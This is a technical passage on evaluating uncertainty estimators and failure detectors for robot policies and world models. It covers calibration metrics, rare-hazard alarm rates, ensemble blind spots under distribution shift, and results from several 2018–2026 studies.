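The usual measure of ranking is the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC). The curve plots the share of hazards detected against the share of safe cases that raise an alarm, as the alarm threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen safe case, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

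The table compares three predictors on the 200 predictions above. Here the AUROC is the chance that a correct prediction has a higher confidence than an incorrect one.

| Confidence levels | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.075 | 0.2000 | 0.59 |
| 0.725 for everything | 0 | 0.1994 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.65 (recalibrated) | 0 | 0.1938 | 0.59 |

Recalibration leaves the AUROC unchanged because it keeps the predictions in the same order, so an estimator with a high AUROC can still give wrong probabilities. The probabilities can also be uninformative even when the ECE is low.

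In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested ways to estimate, during a run, the probability that a vision-language-action policy would complete its task. The policy succeeded in about 91% of simulated runs. One baseline, the "success prior", gave every run the success rate of earlier runs. Their method, VLAConf, measures how well the successful demonstrations cover the current situation, then converts this into a probability using recorded successes and failures.

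| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success prior | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on the policy's features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| DeepSVDD (a novelty detector) | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

VLAConf had the best Brier score and AUROC but the worst ECE, and a designer who looked only at ECE would have chosen the constant.

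The same comparison with a constant makes VLAConf's results on a real robot arm less impressive. Its Brier scores were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always predicting each task's actual success rate would have scored 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. Within each task, VLAConf's estimates were therefore no better than a constant, although nobody knows those success rates in advance.

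### When hazards are rare

Suppose 1% of a robot's steps are hazardous, and a detector catches 90% of them but also raises a false alarm on 5% of safe steps. In 10,000 steps, it catches 90 of the 100 hazards and raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 safe steps, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, give the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule:

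share of alarms that are real = *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

where *π* is the share of cases that are hazardous, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. If half of the test cases are failures, 95% of the same detector's alarms are real. With 1% hazards, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9% for even half of the alarms to be real. Benchmarks with many failures can therefore make a detector look much less annoying than it would be in use.

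The AUROC doesn't show this problem, because the detection and false-alarm rates don't depend on how common hazards are. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) warns that when positive cases are rare, the AUROC doesn't account for precision, the share of alarms that are real. An alternative is the *area under the precision–recall curve* (AUPRC), where recall is the share of hazards detected. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases, so 0.35 is far better than guessing if 1% of cases are positive and worse if half are.

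*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the AUPRC is not generally better than the AUROC for comparing models when events are rare, although many researchers prefer it in that case. The AUPRC can favor improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. For a robot, it might rise more with better detection in a cluttered warehouse than in a quiet corridor. Neither the AUROC nor the AUPRC measures performance at a particular threshold, so a designer also needs the detection and false-alarm rates at that threshold.

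### Crashes averted against time autonomous

McAllister and colleagues scored uncertainty estimators by how many crashes a robot car would avoid if it acted on the estimates. Their 2018 networks are small by today's standards, but their scoring method is still useful.

Their collision predictor takes a 64-by-36-pixel image and the next 16 steering commands, and predicts whether the car will collide at each of the next 16 time steps. Repeated sampling gives a mean *m* and standard deviation *s* for the time to collision. The car asks for help when *m* − *βs* < 2 seconds, the stopping rule described earlier. Raising *β* prevents more crashes but reduces how much of the time the car drives itself, so varying *β* gives a trade-off curve for each estimator. The scoring assumes a person asked for help always prevents the crash.

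They also tried to make unfamiliar images easier for the predictor to handle. A *variational autoencoder* is an autoencoder that compresses an image into a probability distribution over short codes, here of 32 numbers. McAllister and colleagues trained one on images from the training environments, so the images it rebuilds tend to look familiar. When the car sees a new image *x*\*, the autoencoder draws several codes *z* for it and rebuilds an image *x* from each. The collision predictor then runs on the rebuilt images. With *A* for the steering commands, *w* for the predictor's weights and *D* for the training data, this approximates

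*p*(*y* | *x*\*, *A*) = ∫∫∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *A*, *w*) *p*(*w* | *D*) *p*(*x* | *z*) *p*(*z* | *x*\*) d*w* d*x* d*z*.

If only the ceiling is new, the rebuilt images may differ in color but lead to the same collision prediction, so *s* stays small. If a strange object is in the way, the rebuilt images may show different things in its place, and *s* grows. The method relies on the autoencoder producing sensible codes for images unlike its training data, which is not guaranteed.

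In the first simulated test, the car trained in three environments and was scored on 30,000 motions in a fourth, which had the same layout but different wall and floor textures. Rebuilding the images improved results for all the predictors. The second test added traffic cones, which the car had never seen. Rebuilding the images also helped in this test, at least when the car drove itself most of the time. The uncertainty rose when a cone came into view.

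The last test used recorded drives of a real remote-controlled car. The training data were 53,018 motions from one building, and the test data were 29,138 motions from another with different hallways, floors and walls. The table gives the percentage of crashes averted when the car drove itself 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

| Method | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image likelihood alone | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
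| Single network | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| Single network, rebuilt images | 87.5 | 76.1 | 50.8 |
| Dropout | 82.0 | 74.9 | 56.8 |
| Dropout, rebuilt images | 88.9 | 79.1 | 56.6 |
| Ensemble | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Ensemble, rebuilt images | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 |

At 90% autonomy, the ensemble averted 65% of crashes and the single network averted 51%, so measuring disagreement among the ensemble's networks helped a lot. Reconstructing the images helped when the car requested help often, but made almost no difference at 90% autonomy.

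Image likelihood, which stops the car whenever the autoencoder assigns an image low probability, did worse than chance. It averted 7.6% of crashes, while stopping at random 10% of the time would avert about 10%. This may be because the view just before a crash is often a large plain wall, which is easy for an autoencoder to model. Adding this signal to the single network's stopping rule reduced the crashes averted at 90% autonomy from 50.7% to 7.6%, even though McAllister and colleagues had tuned the combined rule.

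The change of building mattered more than the choice of estimator. In the training building, the ensemble averted 92.5% of crashes at 90% autonomy and the single network averted 88.7%. In the new building, even the best method missed about a third of crashes. These scores all come from recorded data, and the team knew of no method of this kind that came with a guarantee.

### Early warnings inside a large policy

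In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) looked for signs of coming failure inside OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language-action policy. They ran the policy 20 times per condition on each of five tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated household tasks. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%.

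At each step, they recorded the activity of one of the policy's internal layers and trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read this activity, to recognize the steps shortly before a failure. On failed runs with the black rectangle, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.972. Another method, which measured how much the policy's actions changed when the image shifted slightly, had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

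The probe's AUPRC was 0.352. This is far better than chance, because only a few percent of the steps came just before a failure, but it also means that many of the steps the probe flagged were not close to a failure.

The probe did much worse when Mahato and Ren moved the camera image instead of covering part of it. Without refitting, its AUROC fell to 0.689. They also changed the colors, but the policy then succeeded in all 100 runs, so there were no failures to detect.

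To turn the score into warnings, they set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with unaltered images. The best probe still averaged 3.32 warnings per run on those same runs. Warnings were active for only 2.6% of steps, but a run has hundreds of steps, so even this low rate leads to several interruptions. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the policy also failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images.

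The 0.972 is probably too optimistic. Mahato and Ren fitted and tested the probe on separate runs, but with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have partly learned to recognize those situations. They also fitted it to the last 20 steps before failure but tested it on the last 15. Automatic rules decided when a failure had happened, and nobody checked them. If no rule detected a failure, the time limit counted as the moment of failure, which may be long after the robot could have recovered. Mahato and Ren therefore describe their result as separating past cases and do not claim to predict failures in new episodes.

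Acting on the warnings also changed the results. When the black rectangle was in place and the robot paused at each warning, the AUROC fell to 0.815 and warnings rose to ten per run. Pausing leads to situations that would not otherwise have occurred, and these runs may also have been less like the fitting data.

### Pooling confidence over an episode

A policy produces a confidence value at every step, but a task succeeds or fails as a whole. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how to combine these values. For each of seven parts of an action, such as moving up or closing the gripper, OpenVLA assigns probabilities to 256 options and chooses one. The entropy of those probabilities measures the model's uncertainty about that choice.

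Averaging the entropy over a whole run can hide a short, decisive moment of doubt. Taking the highest value has the opposite problem, because successful runs also contain brief spikes. Tang and colleagues instead averaged over a sliding window and took the highest window average. A made-up example with two runs of 300 steps shows the difference:

| Run | Average | Highest step | Highest 20-step average |
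|---|---|---|---|
| Fails: entropy 1.0, except 3.0 for 20 steps | 1.13 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Succeeds: entropy 1.2, except 4.0 for one step | 1.21 | 4.0 | 1.34 |

Only the sliding window gives the failed run the higher score.

On LIBERO-10, the overall average had an AUROC of 0.468, slightly worse than guessing, while a window of 70 steps gave 0.699. Giving more weight to moments when the robot's movements kept changing direction raised this to 0.738. Tuning the window and all the weights on separate runs gave 0.838. Settings tuned on a different set of tasks gave 0.715, so much of the improvement from tuning seems specific to the tasks. On two of the four task sets, the tuning gave less weight to changes of direction.

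Some of the window's advantage may also come from the length of the runs. In LIBERO, a failed run continues until the time limit, and the highest value in a longer run tends to be higher. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues avoid this by comparing runs of a task only up to the length of the shortest one.

### Linking confidence to task success

A policy's confidence in its actions may have little to do with whether it will succeed. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of a moving, empty gripper. If the human demonstrators opened and closed it at random, the policy will be unsure whether to open or close it, even though either choice is fine.

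They therefore train a separate predictor on whether each run succeeded, and score it with a Brier score at each point in the run. The best possible prediction at step *t* is the probability of success given everything seen so far. Reinforcement learning already has methods for estimating this quantity, which it calls the value function. One of them, *temporal-difference learning*, trains each prediction *f*ₜ to match the next one, and only the last to match the outcome *y*:

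loss = Σ (*f*ₜ − *f*ₜ₊₁)² + (*f*_T − *y*)²,

where the sum covers all steps before the last step *T*, and *f*ₜ₊₁ comes from a copy of the network that the training updates only occasionally.

With one policy, π₀, this reduced the Brier score on unseen tasks from 0.172 to 0.097 and raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.83. With OpenVLA, the same change improved the Brier score from 0.255 to 0.218 but lowered the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.65, so the probabilities became more accurate overall while the ranking got worse. A predictor trained on OpenVLA in simulation also failed on a real WidowX robot arm. Its AUROC was 0.54 and its Brier score was 0.413, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

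Another option is to train the policy itself to be less confident when it is likely to fail. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) did this with OpenVLA, using pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task. The AUROC of the policy's confidence rose from 0.449 to 0.733. Average task success fell from 58% to 55%, but with only 100 test situations and three training runs, this could be chance. A simple linear probe that left the policy unchanged had an AUROC of 0.644, and the gap between it and the retrained policy could also be chance.

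### What an alarm is worth

An alarm is most useful if it comes before the failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compared alarm times with failure times marked by a language model. In one setting, correct alarms from an existing detector, SAFE-MLP, came on average 27% of the run's length after the failure began. *ReAP* (2026) found a trade-off on OpenVLA, where one detector warned early but caught few failures and another was more accurate but warned late.

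Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as detected only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. They plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate and report the area under the curve for false-alarm rates up to 40%, as a percentage of the maximum. On a real robot, their detector scored 47.6 on familiar tasks and 25.8 on an unfamiliar one. A detector that alarmed at random would score about 20 if all its alarms came in time.

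Even an early alarm can do more harm than good. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated when it pays to stop a robot and restart the task. The highest false-alarm rate at which this saves time is

*f*\* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *d* × (time saved per detected failure) / (extra time per false alarm),

where *p* is the share of attempts that fail and *d* is the share of failures detected.

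Suppose that 10 of every 100 attempts fail, that a failed attempt takes 20 seconds and a successful one 10, and that a reset takes 60. A perfect detector that stops every failure immediately saves 10 × 20 = 200 seconds. A false alarm at the start of a good attempt adds about 69 seconds. The reset takes 60 and completing the task afterwards takes about 19, including possible further failures, whereas the original attempt needed only 10. About three false alarms in the 90 good attempts cancel the saving, so *f*\* is about 3.2%.

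For the policies and simulated tasks that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested, the limit for an ideal detector was between 2.0% and 3.3%. The real detectors passed standard measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. In 15 comparisons based on the cost of completing a task, no detector did better than never intervening.

This result applies only to failures that waste time and do no other harm, because every failure in the data was a run that reached the time limit. If each failure in the example also caused damage that took ten minutes to repair, and an alarm prevented that damage, false alarms in up to about half of the good attempts would be acceptable by the same reasoning.

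The right response to an alarm can also make a weak detector useful. *MOON* (2026) studied simulated agents that follow written directions through a building. On one benchmark, 29% of the runs with an alarm would have succeeded without intervention. Of every 100 runs with an alarm, clearing the agent's memory at the alarm turned about 21 from failure to success and 14 from success to failure. Adding a learned recovery policy changed those numbers to 31 and 13, raising the net gain from about 6 successful runs to 18.

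### Checklist for a reported score

- How common were failures in the test, and how common will they be in use? The formula for rare hazards gives the share of alarms that will be real.
- What would a constant prediction have scored? For a score measured over whole runs, what would simply counting the steps have scored?
- Did the test use the same tasks, starting positions, buildings or random seeds as the training?
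- Does each test case represent a single step or a whole run? Neighboring steps are so similar that thousands of them may come from only a few separate failures, which limits what a test can show (see "How much testing would be enough").
- Which data did the researchers use to choose the threshold, the window and the other settings?
- How many alarms does the detector raise in an hour of normal operation?
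- How long before the failure did the alarm come, and how did the researchers decide when the failure began?
- What did the robot do after an alarm, and how many good runs did this spoil?

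## Testing under changed conditions and why estimators fail there

An estimator's score can drop sharply when conditions change, as it did for Mahato and Ren's probe when the camera image moved. To find such drops, a *shift test* changes the conditions and checks whether the uncertainty estimate rises when the predictions get worse.

### Building a shift test

The test runs the same predictor under the original and the changed conditions and records the estimated uncertainty and the true error at every step. The designer should change one condition at a time, because if the lighting, the floor and the camera angle all change and the car crashes, nobody can tell which change the estimator missed.

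| Change | Example | Effect on the images |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Dimmer light, blur, a new carpet | Most pixels change |
| Objects | A traffic cone, a glass door | Part of the image changes, sometimes very little |
| Viewpoint | A camera tilted by five degrees | Familiar things appear in unfamiliar places |
| Dynamics | A heavier load, a weaker motor, a wet floor | Possibly none until the robot moves |
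| Timing | Images that arrive late, a slower control cycle | Each image looks normal |

Changes in dynamics and timing are easy to forget because they aren't visible in a photograph. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, doubled gravity and halved motor strength in simulated walking and running. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, gave a simulated arm's world model images that were two or four steps old, and separately doubled or halved the length of its time step. In one example from *ε-WM* (2026), a robot arm picks up a load of about 1.4 kg shortly before the prediction starts, and its joint friction changes at the same time. Changing both at once is realistic, but there is no way to tell which change caused an error.

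Testing each change at several strengths shows whether the uncertainty estimate grows with the error. In simulation, the designer can find the true error by resetting the simulator to the same state and playing the same actions. On a real robot, the designer has to measure it with something other than the camera under test, such as a motion-capture system.

Tests of a world model should measure error in the quantities that matter for the task. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) changed the motor commands of a simulated running robot and compared the real effect on its speed with the effect that a world model predicted five steps ahead. In three trained copies of one model, the overall predicted change in the latent state pointed in nearly the right direction (a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect). But the part of the change that encodes speed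 pointed in an almost unrelated direction and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Predicting no effect on speed would have been more accurate, yet a test of the overall latent error would not have revealed the problem.

If the error and the uncertainty estimate both rise, the estimator has detected the shift. If only the error rises, the estimator has missed it, and if only the estimate rises, the result is a false alarm. If neither changes, the shift was harmless and the test doesn't show whether the estimator would miss a harmful one.

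### The 2019 benchmark and later results

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty estimators under distribution shift. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger photos in 1,000 categories). They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur, at five strengths each, giving 80 shifted versions of each test set. The table shows the median expected calibration error across these versions and the error that a quarter of them exceeded.

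| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational last layer | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

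Every method got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling, tuned on undistorted images, worked well for mild distortions and much less well for strong ones. On a separate dataset of online advertisements, it gave a worse Brier score under shift than no correction did. Ensembles were the most robust overall. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help, so the advantage probably came from averaging different networks rather than from extra capacity.

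Even so, the ensemble's confidence was off by 11 points or more on a quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets. Images from new categories were harder still. Most methods trained on handwritten digits gave confident answers about images that weren't digits.

Later work supports the ranking of methods. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, added noise to a toy classification problem. Ensembles and a variational method became less certain as the noise grew, while dropout's uncertainty barely changed. The result is less reassuring for robot control because the networks received the noise level as an extra input, which made the task easier than handling images from a dirty lens.

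For world models, the reliability of uncertainty estimates depends heavily on the actions. Vakalis measured how well disagreement among five predictors ranked their errors. The rank correlation was 0.68 with actions from a trained policy but 0.03, no better than guessing, with random actions. Vakalis also varied the starting situations and the actions separately, and the ranking got worse when either moved away from the training data. Image-classification benchmarks can't test for this problem because a classifier takes no actions.

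### What the training data leave open

A Bayesian network has a distribution over its weights, and it is tempting to think that this distribution covers everything the network doesn't know. It covers only which weights fit the training data. Suppose a tiny predictor computes

*f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂,

where *x*₂ measures glare and was zero in every training image. The weight *w*₂ had no effect on any training example, so Bayes' rule leaves its distribution exactly as it was before training. If the designer gave *w*₂ a standard deviation of *τ* beforehand, glare adds an uncertainty of *τx*₂. The estimate does rise with glare, but its size reflects the designer's choice of *τ* and contains no information about what glare really does.

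An ensemble can do worse when it is trained with weight decay, a common penalty that pulls weights towards zero. Nothing in the data pulls *w*₂ the other way, so it shrinks towards zero in every member. Glare then has almost no effect on any member's output, and the members' disagreement stays small however bright the glare gets.

The model may also be wrong in ways that no choice of weights can fix. For example, a predictor that sees one image at a time can't measure how fast a person is walking. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, points out that the spread among ensemble members estimates at most the uncertainty about the weights, so it leaves out this kind of error.

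### Confidence that grows with distance

Most vision networks use *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that classifiers of this type become extremely confident on extreme inputs. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region its raw scores for the classes are *f*(*x*) = *Vx* + *a*, with a fixed matrix *V* and vector *a*. If *V* has no two identical rows in any region, then for almost every input *x* and every *ε* > 0 there is a factor *α* > 0 and a class *k* for which

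*p*ₖ(*αx*) ≥ 1 − *ε*,

where *p*ₖ is the probability that the network gives to class *k*. As *α* grows, this probability approaches 1.

A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and never leaves it. From there on, the gap between the top score and the others grows linearly with distance. If the gap between two classes is 0.3*α* + 0.2 at distance *α*, the network's confidence is 62% at *α* = 1, 96% at *α* = 10 and 99.99% at *α* = 30. Temperature scaling divides the gap by a constant, which only delays the rise in confidence.

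Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so real images can't be scaled up forever, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. The theorem gives reason for caution about how these networks extrapolate, but it can't be used to predict how confident a network will be about a particular foggy photograph.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a partial remedy needs only a distribution over the weights of the last layer. For two classes, such as crash and no crash, let *φ* be the features that enter the last layer, *μ* the mean of its weights and *Σ* their covariance. The raw score *μ*ᵀ*φ* then becomes approximately

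*z* = *μ*ᵀ*φ* / √(1 + (π/8) *φ*ᵀ*Σφ*).

Far from the data, the numerator and the denominator both grow in proportion to the distance, so *z* levels off and the confidence stays below 1. The table shows this for a single feature with a mean weight of 2.

| Standard deviation of the weight | Confidence at *φ* = 1 | Confidence at *φ* = 10 | Limit far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary network) | 88% | over 99.99% | 100% |
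| 1 | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 78% | 83% | 83% |

The confidence now has a ceiling, but in this example it is still higher far away than nearby. Raising the standard deviation lowers the ceiling but also makes the network less confident about familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues describe the same trade-off. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same three researchers added a term that makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance instead of its square. The denominator then outgrows the numerator, so the confidence falls towards 50%.

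A Bayesian last layer doesn't help if the earlier layers discard the information that distinguishes unfamiliar inputs, because it receives only *φ*. It also helps little under moderate shifts if the features change only slightly. In the 2019 benchmark, networks with a variational last layer were about as badly calibrated as ordinary ones, although Kristiadi and colleagues used a different approximation.

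### Errors that every member shares

The members of an ensemble usually have the same architecture and training data, so they can all make the same mistake. Suppose the true value is *y* and member *i* predicts *y* + *b* + *d*ᵢ, where the *d*ᵢ average to zero. The ensemble's average is wrong by *b*, but the spread depends only on the *d*ᵢ, so a larger *b* doesn't increase it.

Singh measured how far an ensemble's spread understates the error in a published world model of a four-legged robot, which predicts the robot's own joint and body measurements without a camera. The ensemble's five members share 89% of their parameters. Their disagreement ranked errors over 100 steps very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the true value lay within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, compared with the 68% expected for a normal distribution.

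The published model feeds the members' average prediction back to all of them at every step, which stops their differences from building up. Letting each member continue from its own prediction raised the figure from 4.6% to 33%. Multiplying the spread by a constant isn't enough either, because the required factor rose from 6.6 after one step to 42 after 368 steps.

Training an ensemble's networks separately makes its spread a better guide to its error. After one step, the squared error was 7.6 times what the spread implied for Singh's own ensembles with shared parameters, and 2.6 times for five networks trained separately. These figures come from only four independent stretches of data, and the separate networks had more parameters in total, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The spread was too small in both cases even though conditions hadn't changed,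 since all the data came from one robot with one gait on flat ground.

### The slippery-zone car

Cao and Bansal built a small experiment that isolates a shared error. A simulated car has to avoid an obstacle, and its world model receives the scene as an image. They trained the model on 1,500 drives, all at the car's normal speed. Then they added a "slippery" zone that multiplies the speed by 1.5 and drove the car through it towards the obstacle.

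They compared three signals. The first was the Jensen–Rényi divergence of an ensemble that predicts the next latent state, the score that Seo and colleagues use. Another, from a different safety filter, checks whether the model's estimates of future safety agree from one step to the next. The third was the gap between the latent state that the model had predicted and the one it inferred from the next image,

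*e*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *ẑ*ₜ‖,

where *ẑ*ₜ is the prediction for step *t* and *z*ₜ the state inferred once the image arrives.

The car entered the zone at step 10. The ensemble's score hardly changed and stayed below its alarm threshold until the collision. The consistency score remained at zero for several steps. The gap *e*ₜ rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, early enough that a filter based on it could steer the car away.

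The ensemble failed because its members agreed on a wrong prediction. For illustration, suppose the car normally moves 10 centimetres per step and the five members predict between 9.9 and 10.1. In the zone, the car moves 15 centimetres, but the members still predict about 10 because that was correct for every similar image and action in the training data. Their predictions differ by only about 2 millimetres, even though all of them are wrong by about 5 centimetres. Cao and Bansal also mapped the ensemble's score over many positions and headings of the car and found no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone.

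This is one simulated scenario, designed to expose the weakness, so we can't estimate from it how often such failures happen. But it shows that a world model can be wrong without disagreement rising.

An ensemble also failed to flag a problem on a real robot arm that had to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When Cao and Bansal delayed the camera images by ten steps, the predictions were poor, but the ensemble's uncertainty score stayed below its threshold in the run they show in detail. They suspect that the delayed images still look like training images, so the ensemble members make similar predictions.

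### Strange situations, familiar latent states

Most uncertainty scores for world models use the latent state, whether they measure distance, density or disagreement. Feature collapse, where different images get nearly the same features, therefore affects all of these scores. A designer can check for it by training a simple readout to recover an important quantity from the latent state, such as free distance ahead, and testing the readout on encoded images from the changed conditions. If the readout fails, a low uncertainty score is little evidence that the model's predictions are reliable.

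A world model can also drift back to familiar states during its own predictions. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the *recurrent state-space model*, the type of world model used in the popular Dreamer systems. The team trained models on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run, with five training runs per task. They measured uncertainty as the disagreement among five extra networks that predicted the next latent state.

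For each training run, the researchers chose ten familiar starting states, where disagreement was lowest, and ten unfamiliar ones, where it was highest. The model then predicted 50 steps from each state without receiving any new images. The researchers ran the same actions in the simulator to find the true outcome, then compared the predicted and true positions of the robot's body.

The uncertainty was correctly high at the start of the unfamiliar runs, but it quickly fell to the level of the familiar runs while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an *attractor*, meaning that the model's transitions pull an unusual state towards regions with plenty of training data, where the ensemble members agree. Seo's simulated car, which "teleports" to a safe place when it should hit an obstacle, looks like an extreme case of this.

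They picked the unfamiliar starts because of their high scores, so some fall in the score was likely anyway, but that can't explain the growing error. Their evidence for the attractor comes mainly from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, which they describe as observations rather than definitive findings. In a comparison model that works directly on body measurements instead of images, the predictions became unstable and the uncertainty stayed high, so the warning remained visible.

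The drift also made the models consistently predict higher rewards than the simulator gave, perhaps because the training data best covers the states of a robot that is doing well. A planner that compares imagined futures may therefore prefer those in which the model has wrongly replaced a fall with a normal stride. The reward predictions were accurate when new images corrected the latent state at every step, so short predictions with frequent corrections are safer than long ones.

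### Predictions that barely respond to the controls

A robot's training data often contain few dangerous actions. Near an obstacle, a careful driver steers away, so the data include many images of the obstacle but hardly any examples of steering towards it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* that world models trained on such data learn to predict nearly the same next state whatever the steering command. The prediction for a dangerous command then resembles the safe transitions in the training data, and the uncertainty score stays low.

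They proved when this must happen. Let *u*\* be a command from the training data and *d* the distance from it to a new command. The true next latent state moves by at least *md*, while the predicted one moves by at most *Ld*, with *L* smaller than *m*. At *u*\*, the prediction error is *ε*₀ and the score is below the alarm threshold by a margin *γ*. The score changes by at most *K* for each unit that the prediction moves. If these bounds hold near *u*\*, every nearby command with

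(*E* + *ε*₀) / (*m* − *L*) < *d* ≤ *γ* / (*KL*)

has a prediction error above *E* and raises no alarm. The left side follows because the truth and the prediction move apart by at least (*m* − *L*)*d*, of which the initial error can hide at most *ε*₀. The right side follows because the score rises by at most *KLd*, which is too little to use up the margin.

With *m* = 1, *L* = 0.2, *ε*₀ = 0.05, *γ* = 0.1, *K* = 1 and *E* = 0.15, the score misses the error for every command between 0.25 and 0.5 away from *u*\*. If the model responds more strongly, with *L* = 0.8, the lower limit rises to 1.0 and the upper limit falls to 0.125, so no command satisfies both. Failure is then no longer guaranteed, but the score may still miss some errors.

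Yu and colleagues therefore added a training penalty for predictions that respond too weakly to the controls. They applied it only where training data are plentiful, since forcing a response elsewhere could make the predictions worse. To test the penalty, they let a random controller drive and used each score to reject unfamiliar actions. The table gives the share of runs without a collision.

| Score | Simulated car, before | Simulated car, after | Real robot, before | Real robot, after |
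|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training examples | 60% | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Flow matching (a density model) | 91% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 38% | 44% | 15% | 75% |

The penalty helped with every score, but the choice of score mattered more on the simulated car. Ensembles did worst there, and Yu and colleagues observed that disagreement could fall as the steering moved further from the training data, because all the members had the same weak response. The real-robot figures are rougher. Yu and colleagues report 50 trials, but the ensemble's rates of 15% and 75% would not be whole numbers of runs out of 50, so they presumably come from a different number of trials. The ensemble also used a longer lookahead on the real robot than the other two scores did, so its results can't be compared fairly with theirs.

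A model that responds strongly to motor commands can also be wrong. In Vakalis's running robot, the model overestimated the effect of the commands and got its direction wrong. The penalty favors any response, accurate or not, so a designer still has to compare the predicted effects with real ones.

### Where the estimators do respond

The estimators can still help under changed conditions. Ensembles averted the most crashes when McAllister and colleagues moved their car to an unseen building, and they kept the best calibration in most of the 2019 image tests. In Berger's experiments, disagreement flagged the unfamiliar starting states and became misleading only as the imagined run went on.

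In one test, Cao and Bansal's arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan. The ensemble score flagged this action as unfamiliar, and the filter based on it prevented many of the failures. The ensemble members' predictions disagreed because the training data contained nothing like the jerk, whereas in the car's slippery zone the members agreed on a wrong prediction.

Vakalis also found that disagreement remained informative on two types of world model that were not used to design the test. Its rank correlation with the error was 0.78 for one and 0.42 for the other. Adding a measure of distance from the training data, which had helped on the original models, lowered the correlations to 0.76 and 0.39. Distance by itself gave only 0.52 and 0.14. Disagreement alone is therefore a reasonable default, and a designer should retest any additions on each new model.

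An alarm that catches only some failures can still be useful. Suppose a shift leads to 100 hazards and the ensemble catches 60. If a second check catches half of the rest, 20 go undetected. But the two checks need to fail for different reasons. If both rely on the same latent state, the second may miss the same 40 hazards as the first.

The benefit also depends on what the robot does when the score is low. A robot that drives at a fixed, cautious speed and slows down further when a high score triggers an alarm gains from every correct alarm, as long as false alarms don't delay it too much. A robot that speeds up whenever the score is low takes extra risk in the cases the estimator misses, so a low score is a poor reason to speed up in an unfamiliar place.

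### Failures that no input-based score can reveal

All the ensemble, density and distance scores in this section are computed only from what the robot has observed and what it plans to do. If a dry floor and a wet floor look identical to the camera, and the robot hasn't yet moved on either, each score is the same for both. At any threshold, the alarm sounds as often on the wet floor as on the dry one, so the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate and the AUROC is 0.5. A larger ensemble or a better density model doesn't change this, because the input contains no information about whether the floor is wet.

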